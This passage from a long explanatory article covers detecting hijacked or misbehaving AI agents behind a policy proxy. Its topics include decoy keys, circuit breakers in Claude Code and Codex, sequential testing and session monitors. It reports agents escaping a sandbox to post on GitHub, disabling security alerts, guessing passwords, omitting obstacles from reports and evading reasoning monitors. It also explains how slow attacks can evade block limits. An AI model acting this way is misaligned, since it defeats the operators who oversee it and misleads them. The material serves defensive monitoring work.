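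A policy proxy should produce more informative blocks than this router did. Nearly all the failed attempts were scans, which anyone on the internet can run by having a program try many addresses or ports to see which respond. But alerts about the centre's own machines didn't reliably indicate suspicious activity either. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts. Those they could explain included web crawlers and legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the security team.

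### When false blocks are common

Investigating the shop's 400 false blocks at five minutes each would take 33 hours, about a full day's work for four people. A tired investigator could easily dismiss any blocks from the two hijacked sessions along with the false ones.

People who favour investigating every block can answer that 400 false blocks a day is a sign of bad rules, and that each investigation should end with a correction so that the same false block doesn't happen again and the workload falls. Research on network intrusion rules lends this some support. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites several studies in which rules that weren't specific enough caused analysts a lot of unnecessary work. It also repeats the criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, because they sort the alerts after bad rules have produced them.

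This works well for an agent with a narrow job that rarely changes, but less well for one whose tasks and tools change every month, since each change can bring new false blocks. It also doesn't help with correct blocks, such as those in Sankar and colleagues' tests where the agent had skipped a step or still needed the customer's approval. Loosening those rules would have reduced blocks but made the system less safe.

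### What alerts on harm miss

The break-in behind those 1,101 alerts shows how useful an early warning can be. About a month beforehand, the attacker scanned the centre's machines on five days, and each scan raised an alert. Nobody followed up these alerts, which is understandable because the centre averaged about 750,000 a month.

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, the attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The attacker was also scanning at least 35 other machines inside the centre. The router automatically blocked the scans, and an alert about them came at 03:59. Anyone who had looked up the attacker's address then could have found the connection it had made to the server 17 minutes earlier. An analyst didn't cut off the server until 07:11. The team had other chances to catch the attack, because the server set off 1,100 alerts in those hours as the attacker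 used it against outside targets, but a quieter attacker might have left the block as the only clue.

Alerting on harm also requires that someone can see the harm. Users notice when a website goes down, but when an agent sends a customer list to a thief, the shop still has its copy and nothing appears wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that the network monitoring tool had missed four, including stolen credentials and a data leak. The team learned of those four from users, other tools or outside parties. A shop that alerts only on harm therefore needs a separate way to find it, such as comparing each day's refunds with the orders customers actually returned.

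Attacks also differ from breakdowns because an attacker whose first request is blocked may adapt and try one that the rules permit. Ewaschuk accepts alerts on causes when symptoms would appear too late, as when a system is about to run out of storage. Google's chapter explicitly excludes the analysis of security breaches. Neither author claims that the principle settles the matter for security.

Much of the disagreement disappears if blocks can be investigated without paging anyone. For problems that can wait, Ewaschuk recommends a ticket or a daily report that a specific person is responsible for reviewing. Alerts that go only to a mailing list tend to be ignored. The shop could page someone about a suspicious refund that went through and have a person review blocks each morning, grouped by rule and session. PolicyLayer also recommends filtering blocks by severity, and notes that a pattern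 is often more informative than a single event. Some blocks still need a faster response, because a morning review comes too late to stop an attack that is over in ten minutes.

### Rules that justify an alert on a single block

Both sides have reason to agree that a small set of blocks should reach a person immediately. Google tells engineers never to send an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", but makes an exception for security auditing of very narrow parts of a system. Denning's limit of one for highly sensitive programs is based on the same reasoning. Such an alert has to cover something that no legitimate task requires. For the shop's refund agent, that might be an attempt to change the proxy's rules or read another agent's password.

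The research centre had some success with narrow rules. In one of the attacks its monitoring tool missed, somebody used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. The security team then wrote rules to detect mining. A later mining attack raised only one alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total, and that alert was enough to expose it.

Decoys let an operator create such a rule. A decoy credential, sometimes called a honeytoken, is a password or access key that looks real but doesn't give access to anything. The shop could leave one in a configuration file that its agents can read. No task requires the key, so any attempt to use it deserves immediate attention. If each location holds a different key, the operator can also tell which file the attacker read. Both the proxy and the service that checks the key should be able to raise the alert, because a thief may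 try the key from a computer whose traffic doesn't pass through the proxy.

The alert should fire when an agent uses the key in a decoy file, not when it reads the file, because a coding agent searching a folder for a function name may open every file there, including the decoy.

A decoy tool is harder to get right. The shop might add a tool called `export_all_customers` that only records the call. It would tempt an attacker, but it might also tempt a harmless agent that needs one customer's address. Telling the agent to leave the decoy alone would not be enough, because Uppala's models sometimes chose tools that their instructions had ruled out. AWS's gateway also hides any tool that the rules always refuse, but an operator can get around this by permitting the call and alerting on it, so the decoy works without a block.

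The shop can test a decoy before using it to page anyone by recording every call to it for a month. If no harmless agent touches it in 60,000 sessions, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than one harmless session in 20,000 would, or at most one false alarm every ten days on average. An alert is then worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no attack is under way. An attacker who only wants a $450 refund has no use for a decoy key or customer list, and may get the money through a call that the rules allow.

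## A third view: stop the session after repeated blocks

Few blocks are as clear-cut as an attempt to use a decoy key. For the rest, some designers think a single block means little but several in one session justify stopping the agent automatically. This circuit breaker can act within seconds and doesn't depend on anyone reading a log.

Stopping at the first block would be too drastic. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block. If the shop's false blocks fall at random, a harmless session of 50 calls has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). Over 500 calls the chance is 87%, so an agent would rarely finish a task of that length if the first block ended the session.

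### The circuit breakers in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Claude Code then asks the user for permission again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total keeps growing through the session until it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

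Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where most of its actions need no approval. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent can review the request in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex aborts a turn, which is its work on one message from the user, after three consecutive denials or ten denials within the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the consecutive count.

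Claude Code's limit of 20 total blocks applies however long the session runs, whereas ten denials in 50 reviews is a rate of 20%, far above the usual one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which the reviewer rejected 7 of 720 requests, about 1%. Those requests came from 10,000 actions, and the other 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. At that ratio, 50 reviews cover about 700 actions, and two denials that count as consecutive may have a dozen unreviewed actions between them.

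Claude Code used to end the process when an unattended run reached either limit, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Under the current documentation, the limits no longer stop an unattended agent unless the operator has connected a tool that answers permission requests. Without one, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Anyone who set up overnight jobs relying on the earlier description should add their own way to stop the run.

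Both products distinguish blocks from some cases where the reviewer fails to reach a decision. Claude Code doesn't count a refusal towards its limits if a separate safety check stopped the classifier from reviewing the action. When the review runs on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials.

### What the agent learns from a block

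An agent's response to a block depends partly on the message it receives. In Anthropic's first description of auto mode, each refusal came with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path, without trying to route around the block. In September, the agent received only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason. In most sessions, it now receives the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

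Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons with a stricter instruction. The agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

An agent that can try again after a false block can still finish its task. If the shop's proxy mistakenly stops its agent from emailing a receipt to a customer's new address, the agent can recover with one extra attempt by asking the customer to confirm the address or showing the receipt in the chat. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In their snapshot, it continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

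A Codex user can also approve one retry of a recently denied action, although the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

### How retries change the arithmetic

The shop could adopt the simplest of these rules and stop any session after three consecutive blocks. A session of 50 calls has 48 places where a run of three could begin. If false blocks were independent of each other, the expected number of such runs in a harmless session would be:

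48 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.000003

Across 2,000 sessions a day, that is one mistaken halt about every 160 days. Now suppose that each false block gives the next call a 50% chance of being blocked too, because the agent tries a variation on the same request. The expected number becomes:

48 × 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.048

That is 96 mistaken halts a day, or about one session in 20. The retries would also roughly double the shop's false blocks, to 800 a day. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that one block follows another.

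| Chance that the next call is also blocked | Mistaken halts a day |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 0.006 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 25% | 24 |
| 50% | 96 |
| 75% | 216 |

Halving the chance of a repeat cuts mistaken halts by three-quarters. The small models in Sankar and colleagues' tests averaged 1.6 blocked calls per distinct action when they got no reason for the block, and 1.4 when they got one. If all the repeats had come immediately, the chance of a repeat would have been about 37% without a reason and 27% with one. At the shop, that would mean roughly 50 mistaken halts a day without a reason and 30 with one, so adding a reason to the error message could prevent about 20 a day without any change to the limit.

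Anthropic's engineering article describes its limits on repeated blocks as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Its current documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Both can be true, but if missing context is the usual cause, most halts mean the classifier needs more information from the user, and only a few are signs of an attack.

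### Wald's sequential test

A limit of three consecutive blocks leaves out most of what happens in a session, because one allowed call resets the count to zero. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more principled method, sequential hypothesis testing, which updates the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used Wald's method to find computers that scan a network for machines to attack. Scanners guess at addresses, so most of their connections fail, while ordinary visitors usually know where they are going. After each attempt, the test updates a likelihood ratio:

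Λ = P(outcomes so far, if a scanner) ÷ P(outcomes so far, if harmless)

The ratio starts at 1. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless visitor's connections succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and each success divides it by 4.

To set the two limits, the operator chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of flagging a harmless visitor, and β, the lowest acceptable chance of detecting a scanner:

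Upper limit = β ÷ α
Lower limit = (1 − β) ÷ (1 − α)

With α at 0.01 and β at 0.99, the limits are 99 and 1/99. The test classifies the visitor as a scanner if the ratio reaches the upper limit and as harmless if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise, it continues with the next connection. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test needs at least four connections.

A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless visitor to produce any given sequence of outcomes that reaches the upper limit. The chance of flagging a harmless visitor is therefore at most 1/99, or just over 1%, if the assumed success rates are right and each connection's outcome is independent of the others.

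Jung and colleagues compared the test with two intrusion detection systems that used fixed limits. Bro flagged a computer after failed connections to 20 addresses (for some services it counted successful ones too), and Snort after connections to five addresses within 60 seconds. These are the results for one day's traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory:

| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
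|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Apparently harmless computers flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses tried before a known scanner was flagged | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |

The second row makes the sequential test look better than it is. Jung and colleagues had no independent record of the undetected scanners, so they labelled a computer as a suspect if at least 80% of the addresses it tried had failed, which is close to what the test itself measures. They call their own argument "nearly circular". The test's speed against known scanners is stronger evidence, because Bro had identified those scanners by its own count. Nearly all the harmless computers that the test flagged were web crawlers and proxies, which do try many addresses.

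### The test applied to an agent

To use the test on agents, the shop needs a block rate for harmless sessions and another for hijacked ones. It might assume 5% for harmless sessions, well above its measured 0.4%, to leave room for agents that skip a step. Jung and colleagues were similarly cautious in order to protect web crawlers. The rate for hijacked sessions is harder to know, and the 40% used here is only a guess. A block then multiplies the ratio by 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, and an allowed call by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. With the same limits as before, a session might go like this:

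| Call | Decision | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allowed | 0.63 |
| Refund $620 | Blocked | 5.1 |
| Email the customer list to an outside address | Blocked | 40 |
| Look up another order | Allowed | 26 |
| Send a refund to an unknown card | Blocked | 204 |

The fifth call takes the ratio past 99, and the proxy halts the session. A rule that halts a session after three consecutive blocks would not have stopped it, because the second lookup reset the count.

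Jung and colleagues' test stops monitoring a visitor once it classifies them as harmless. With the shop's figures, that would happen after ten allowed calls in a row, which is far too early because an agent can read a hostile message at any point in its session. Letting the ratio keep falling would be no better, because after 40 allowed calls it would take 12 consecutive blocks to raise it to the upper limit. The shop could instead reset the ratio to 1 whenever it reaches the lower limit, but each harmless session would then have several chances to trigger a mistaken halt.

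Even without resets, an α of 1% allows up to 20 mistaken halts a day across 2,000 sessions, when two sessions a day are really hijacked. Lowering α to 0.01% reduces that maximum to one every five days. It also raises the upper limit to 9,900, so an attacker whose first calls are all blocked gets five attempts instead of three.

Retries are a problem here too, because they break the assumption that outcomes are independent. Jung and colleagues counted only the first connection to each address, and the shop could likewise count only the first attempt at each distinct action. This doesn't help when one cause blocks many different actions, as when LEANGUARD refused to let agents register a patient and most of their later calls failed. The harmless block rate can also change suddenly. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*,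 note that many networks constantly add and remove machines and services, and a company's tools and rules change similarly.

### Long sessions, lost work and slow attacks

A fixed limit on total blocks will eventually stop any agent that runs long enough, because false blocks accumulate. At the shop's false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent averages 20 of them in 5,000 calls. A limit on the rate of blocks, such as Codex's, avoids this, but old blocks drop out of the count, so an attacker can get around it by waiting between attempts. Claude Code's limit on the total catches an agent that spaces out its attempts, but it also interrupts some long, harmless sessions.

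Halting a session also interrupts legitimate work. A customer waiting for a refund gets no answer, and the agent may have changed one record but not the next. Pausing the session with its state intact is less disruptive than ending it, provided somebody is available to take over. If each took five minutes to resolve, the shop's 96 mistaken halts would take eight hours a day, compared with 33 hours to investigate all 400 of its original false blocks. A milder response is to limit what the session can do. Schechter, Jung and Berger combined a sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (2004). The shop could similarly let a suspicious session keep reading orders while withholding refunds and outgoing email.

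Handing over to a person works only if that person looks carefully. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Prompts from a circuit breaker are much rarer, which may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of permission requests, so they seem to pay attention to some questions.

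The most serious objection is that these rules can miss slow misbehaviour. One allowed call between attempts avoids three consecutive blocks, and Codex's limits allow nine denials in every 50 reviews. The sequential test has the same weakness. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner can mix in connections to servers it knows will answer. With the shop's figures, five allowed calls more than cancel out one block. If the proxy blocked only 10% of a hijacked agent's actions instead of 40%, a test tuned to that rate would need about 218 distinct actions on average, four times as many as a whole session contains.

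Counting only consequential calls, such as refunds and emails, and not routine lookups would make this kind of padding harder. A circuit breaker also limits how many guesses an attacker gets, so it is useful even if it doesn't catch every attacker. Lawrence Berkeley automatically blocked the scanners that Bro detected. The laboratory reported that an attacker generally broke into a machine within a few hours when this blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it was working.

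An attacker can still start again in a new session. One answer is to track the agent's identity across sessions. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, from the software company MuleSoft, describes a product that does this with a gateway between agents and their models. The gateway reads each agent's identity from a signed token and flags agents for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, prompt injection and anything else the operator describes, but it doesn't count blocks. A person reviews the history and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent, which cuts off its access to the models until someone restores it.

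MuleSoft never quarantines an agent without that review, and the shop example suggests why. All the shop's refund sessions may share one identity, so a quarantine would stop refunds for every customer. If the shop set an automatic limit of 20 blocks per identity, its 400 false blocks a day, spread evenly over ten agents, would come to 40 each and put every agent out of action by about midday. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by sending messages that provoke forbidden calls. Jung and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which an attacker forges an innocent computer's address to get it blocked. Lawrence Berkeley guarded against this with a list of critical computers that its system must never block.

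## A fourth view: judge the whole sequence of actions

Circuit breakers and sequential tests treat each call only as allowed or blocked. The fourth view holds that this discards the most useful evidence. Suppose the proxy stops the shop's agent from emailing an order history to an outside address. In one session, the customer had asked the agent to send it to an accountant, and after the block the agent explained that it couldn't. In another, the agent had just opened a message containing hidden instructions, and after the block it began looking up other customers' orders. Both sessions have one block, and only the surrounding messages and calls show which session is dangerous.

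Context also affects how an operator should respond to a problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The call that disabled them looks like an intruder's when viewed alone, but the conversation suggests that the agent misread the instruction.

A reviewer who checks one action at a time can miss more context the longer an agent works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours, days or weeks. In one internal test, researchers told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the sandbox blocked the model, it kept trying for an hour,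 got out and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. A reviewer needed to know about the researchers' original instruction to see that the post was wrong.

### How a sequence monitor works

A sequence monitor is a second AI model that reads the record of a session and judges it as a whole. Software builds this record by putting the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results in order, along with the agent's written reasoning if the operator has access to it.

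Blocked calls belong in this record even though no tool ran. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that a refusal gives the agent information. An agent that is refused an employee's salary record can infer that the record exists and is protected, which may influence what it does next. Chinaei's system records each refusal and links it to the agent's next call. It can't observe whether the refusal influenced that call, so it may flag harmless calls that happen to follow a block. It stopped the attacks in all three test scenarios, but three are too few to estimate a detection rate.

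The record of blocks should come from the proxy, since an agent's own account may leave them out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

The monitor then scores the session. The detector built by Snowflake, a cloud data company, returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score. The evidence lets a person who receives an alert go straight to the suspicious calls instead of reading all 50.

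Finally, the operator's software assigns a severity, which determines who hears about the session and how soon. The shop might use three levels:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent requests a refund too early, then identifies the customer and tries again | Keep the record |
| Moderate | After a block, the agent looks up orders unrelated to its task | A person reads the session that day |
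| High | The agent follows a hidden instruction to send out the customer list | Pause the session and alert someone |

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents this way. In March 2026 it disclosed that it had covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, IT Brief Australia reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to review them all. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

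The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could catch everything they report and still miss subtle misbehaviour.

The March system reviewed conversations after the fact. By July, OpenAI had built a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user, who could resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a failed attempt to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. The shop would probably want to know if an agent tried to open other customers' accounts, even if the attempt failed.

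OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out a larger system in October, with four layers before any human response:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Small classifiers look for warning signs in the model's internal activity |
| Model-based reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Investigative agent | An agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence |
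| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, software compares the case with network logs |

The probes are deliberately oversensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Internal traffic from Codex skips them and goes straight to the reviewer, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

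Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that these monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, so a replay of the breach is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack. An alert also needs a recipient, and as of late October, OpenAI had switched off alerts to human responders for internal Codex traffic.

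A monitor can judge only the sessions it receives. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that outside researchers tested OpenAI's earlier system in the summer and estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic reviews only 0.2% of some of its internal traffic. Diario TI notes that this traffic included the incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed real systems during cybersecurity tests.

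### Snowflake's two-stage detector

Most companies can't afford to have a strong model read everything. In October, Snowflake described a cheaper arrangement called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD). A lightweight model screens every session and discards those that look harmless. A stronger reasoning model then examines the rest, with added context such as the user's role and permissions. DAAD looks for agents that go beyond a legitimate task and for people who deliberately misuse an agent.

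Snowflake tested the value of this context on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. DAAD initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took account of what they were authorised to do. This is good evidence that context prevents false alarms, but weaker evidence that DAAD would catch a real attacker, particularly one using a tester's account.

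In a second trial, on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, DAAD flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a network scan. Three reasoning models also reviewed every session, including those DAAD had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. Snowflake doesn't say how many dangerous sessions DAAD missed.

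DAAD now processes about 18,000 of Snowflake's internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 36 of them (0.2%). At the same rate, the shop would have no more than four flagged sessions a day, which one person could handle.

### The monitor's own errors

In 2025 even the best monitors raised too many false alarms for routine use. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports tests in which agents tried to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion. The best monitor scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Set to catch most of the sabotage, it would have wrongly flagged more than a fifth of harmless actions. Human readers scored lower, at 0.65, after spending an average of 103 minutes on each transcript.

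Newer monitors are more useful. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. But at the shop, that rate would produce 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough where an operator must catch nearly every case.

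Some of a monitor's errors come from the material it reads. Hall and Thompson recount that the evaluation group METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents' transcripts and found that it often adopted the agent's perspective uncritically. A monitor that reads tool results also reads any hostile instructions in them, but one that skips tool results, as Claude Code's classifier does, misses the hidden message that would explain a strange request.

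Access to an agent's private reasoning made detection nearly perfect in Scale AI's tests. That advantage may be shrinking. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also notes that blocking limits what it can learn about how a model would have acted otherwise. If the proxy blocks a request to open a file, the monitor can't record what the agent would have done with the contents.

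A monitor may also refuse to give a verdict. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. The shop should count such refusals separately, as it does policy errors, so that nobody mistakes an unreviewed session for a safe one.

### Delay, money and privacy

A review at the end of a session comes too late to stop a refund that went out halfway through. A review before every call could stop it, but the customer would have to wait each time, and the monitor would have to reread the whole session so far. For a session of 50 calls of similar length, that means processing about 25 times as much text as a single review at the end. A compromise is to review the session only before consequential calls, such as refunds and outgoing email.

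The price depends mainly on how much text there is to read. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and METR also had about 1.2 million file fragments. A customer-service session is much shorter. If we assume that one review costs the shop 10 cents, reading all 2,000 sessions costs $200 a day.

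Session records also combine customers' names, addresses and order histories, and the monitor may belong to another company. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities before its models process any data, while trying to preserve the patterns that matter for safety. The shop would need to do something similar. If it deletes every email address, the monitor can't distinguish a receipt sent to the customer from one sent to a stranger. Replacing each address with a consistent label, such as "address A", preserves that distinction without revealing who the customer is.

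Outside providers are starting to offer reviews that keep less data. Snowflake helped design OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety reviews without requiring OpenAI to retain the customer's content. No outside person reads the content, and the customer investigates any alerts and decides what to share.

### Using blocks to choose which sessions to read

The shop could combine counting blocks with reading sessions by having a model read only the sessions in which the proxy blocked something. About 18% of its harmless sessions contain at least one false block, so the model would read about 363 of them a day instead of nearly 2,000. At 10 cents each, the daily cost would fall from $200 to about $36. With a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms would fall from 100 a day to 18, although the real number may be higher because sessions with a block look more suspicious.

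This use of blocks handles retries well. Retries caused many mistaken halts under the three-block rule, but here an agent that repeats a blocked request ten times adds only one session to review. The review can also start at the first block, with the proxy holding refunds and outgoing email until the model has finished reading the session. Most customers would not notice the delay.

Requiring two blocks before a review would mean fewer reviews, but the model would never review a session in which the proxy stopped an attacker only once. If false blocks were independent, only about 35 harmless sessions a day would qualify for review. If each block has a 50% chance of leading straight to another, more than 180 would.

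The saving shrinks as sessions get longer. At the same false-block rate, 87% of sessions with 500 calls contain a block, so the model would skip only 13%. Snowflake's approach suits long sessions better because its first stage judges what happened in each one. But it has to run a model on every session, whereas the proxy records blocks anyway.

Blocks help identify hijacked sessions only if those sessions are more likely than harmless ones to contain a block. If only 18% of hijacked sessions contained one, the shop would catch just as many by reviewing 363 sessions at random. Reviewing only sessions with blocks would also miss any hijacked agent that uses only permitted calls.

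OpenAI's system partly addresses the same weakness in its probes by also reviewing a random 5% of the activity that passes them. If the shop did this with its remaining sessions, the model would read about 82 more a day, but still 78% fewer in total than if it read them all. The sample would include only one in 20 of the hijacked sessions that had no blocks. But if there were one such session every day, the sample would include about 18 a year, and the shop could use those the monitor recognised to estimate how many attacks its block count was missing.

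## Telling an attack from a misconfiguration

The number of blocks will jump on some days, however the shop chooses which sessions to read. Somebody will then have to work out whether an attacker, a broken rule or a confused agent caused the jump. How suspicious that person should be depends on how often the proxy blocks agents that nobody has attacked, and the four views rest on different assumptions about that rate.

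### How often proxies block ordinary agents

Published block rates range from less than one in a thousand to one in three, largely because they count different things. In the OpenAI snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer rejected seven of 10,000 actions. Gusto finds a block in about one in ten Claude Code sessions. The same behaviour could produce both figures. If each action independently has a 0.07% chance of being blocked, a session of 150 actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block.

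Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer while their FORGE proxy enforced the company's rules. Each model attempted each task four times. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 airline task-model pairs (22%) and in 72 of the 342 retail pairs (21%). The share of single runs with a block was about half as large, at 11% for the airline. If those blocks had been spread randomly across the airline runs, 38% of the pairs would have had at least one. The actual share was lower because the same tasks were blocked repeatedly.

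The highest figure in the table comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 coding agents on ordinary benchmark tasks under a strict policy modelled on corporate security settings. The policy limited network access, file changes and administrator rights.

| Setting | What was counted | With at least one block |
|---|---|---|
| Codex at OpenAI | Actions | 7 of 10,000 (0.07%) |
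| Codex at OpenAI | Actions sent for review | 7 of 720 (1%) |
| Claude Code at Gusto | Sessions | About 10% |
| FORGE, airline tasks | Single runs | 68 of 600 (11%) |
| FORGE, airline tasks | Task-model pairs, four runs each | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| FORGE, retail tasks | Single runs | 131 of 1,368 (10%) |
| FORGE, retail tasks | Task-model pairs, four runs each | 72 of 342 (21%) |
| Coding agents, strict policy | Single runs | 675 of 2,051 (33%) |

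The proxy's settings matter as much as the unit. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test with 50 legitimate actions, in which the default configuration blocked none and the maximum-security configuration blocked 18. A classifier trained on injected text caused 14 of those 18 blocks because it misclassified ordinary file writes and emails as attacks. In *AGATE* (2026), a system that tracks where data comes from blocked something in six of 11 harmless file-handling scenarios. Five of the eight blocks happened because the agent had legitimately reused text it had read, and two because a check compared file names but not locations.

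The figures also mix false blocks with correct ones. Most of FORGE's blocks seem to have been correct, since the agents had tried to cancel bookings that didn't qualify or add bags that no customer had requested. The agents still finished the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs and 108 of the 131 retail runs that had a block. Gusto's 10% doesn't separate the two kinds, and it comes from a customer story in Anthropic's own announcement. OpenAI warns that the ratios in its snapshot depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings.

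The shop therefore can't use anyone else's normal rate and has to measure its own. Still, at 10% of sessions, it would have 200 a day to investigate, and it would be hard to treat each one as an emergency.

Blocks were weak evidence of an attack in FORGE's tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted attacks, because they were about as common with an attack as without one. Under one policy, FORGE blocked something in 31% of harmless runs and 33% of attacked ones. Under a stricter policy, the shares were 59% and 58%. These figures probably understate the value of a block as evidence, because most "attacked" runs were ordinary work with some hostile text in it. Without FORGE, only 14% of the planted attacks hijacked the agent.

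### Why a fault can look like an attack

An agent that hits a fault often keeps trying, which produces a burst of refused calls much like an intruder's. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this persistence in eight models in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took software bugs that the agents could fix and then broke the environment, for instance by making an administrator account the owner of the source files or removing a package that the program needed. The agents could not remove some of these barriers without outside help.

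For each run, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. In runs with the administrator's files, this was the step by which the agent had been refused an edit and had either checked who owned the files or been refused a change to their permissions. Agents facing a persistent barrier reached this point after 7.5 steps on average. They then made a mean of 38.9 further calls, and about a third of the runs used all 80 steps. The mean for each model ranged from about 10 further calls for GPT-5.6 Terra to 68 for Kimi K2.5.

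These were faults in the environment, not refusals by a policy proxy, and newer models may behave differently. An agent may also accept a block that comes with a reason more easily than an unexplained error. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If half of those 39 calls hit the same barrier, 20 stuck sessions would produce about 400 blocks, as many as the shop normally has in a day.

Stuck agents also do things that would alarm a security team. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18% of its runs against persistent barriers, mostly by guessing passwords. Other models tried to read protected credentials. None of these runs involved an attacker. Every unsafe request Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

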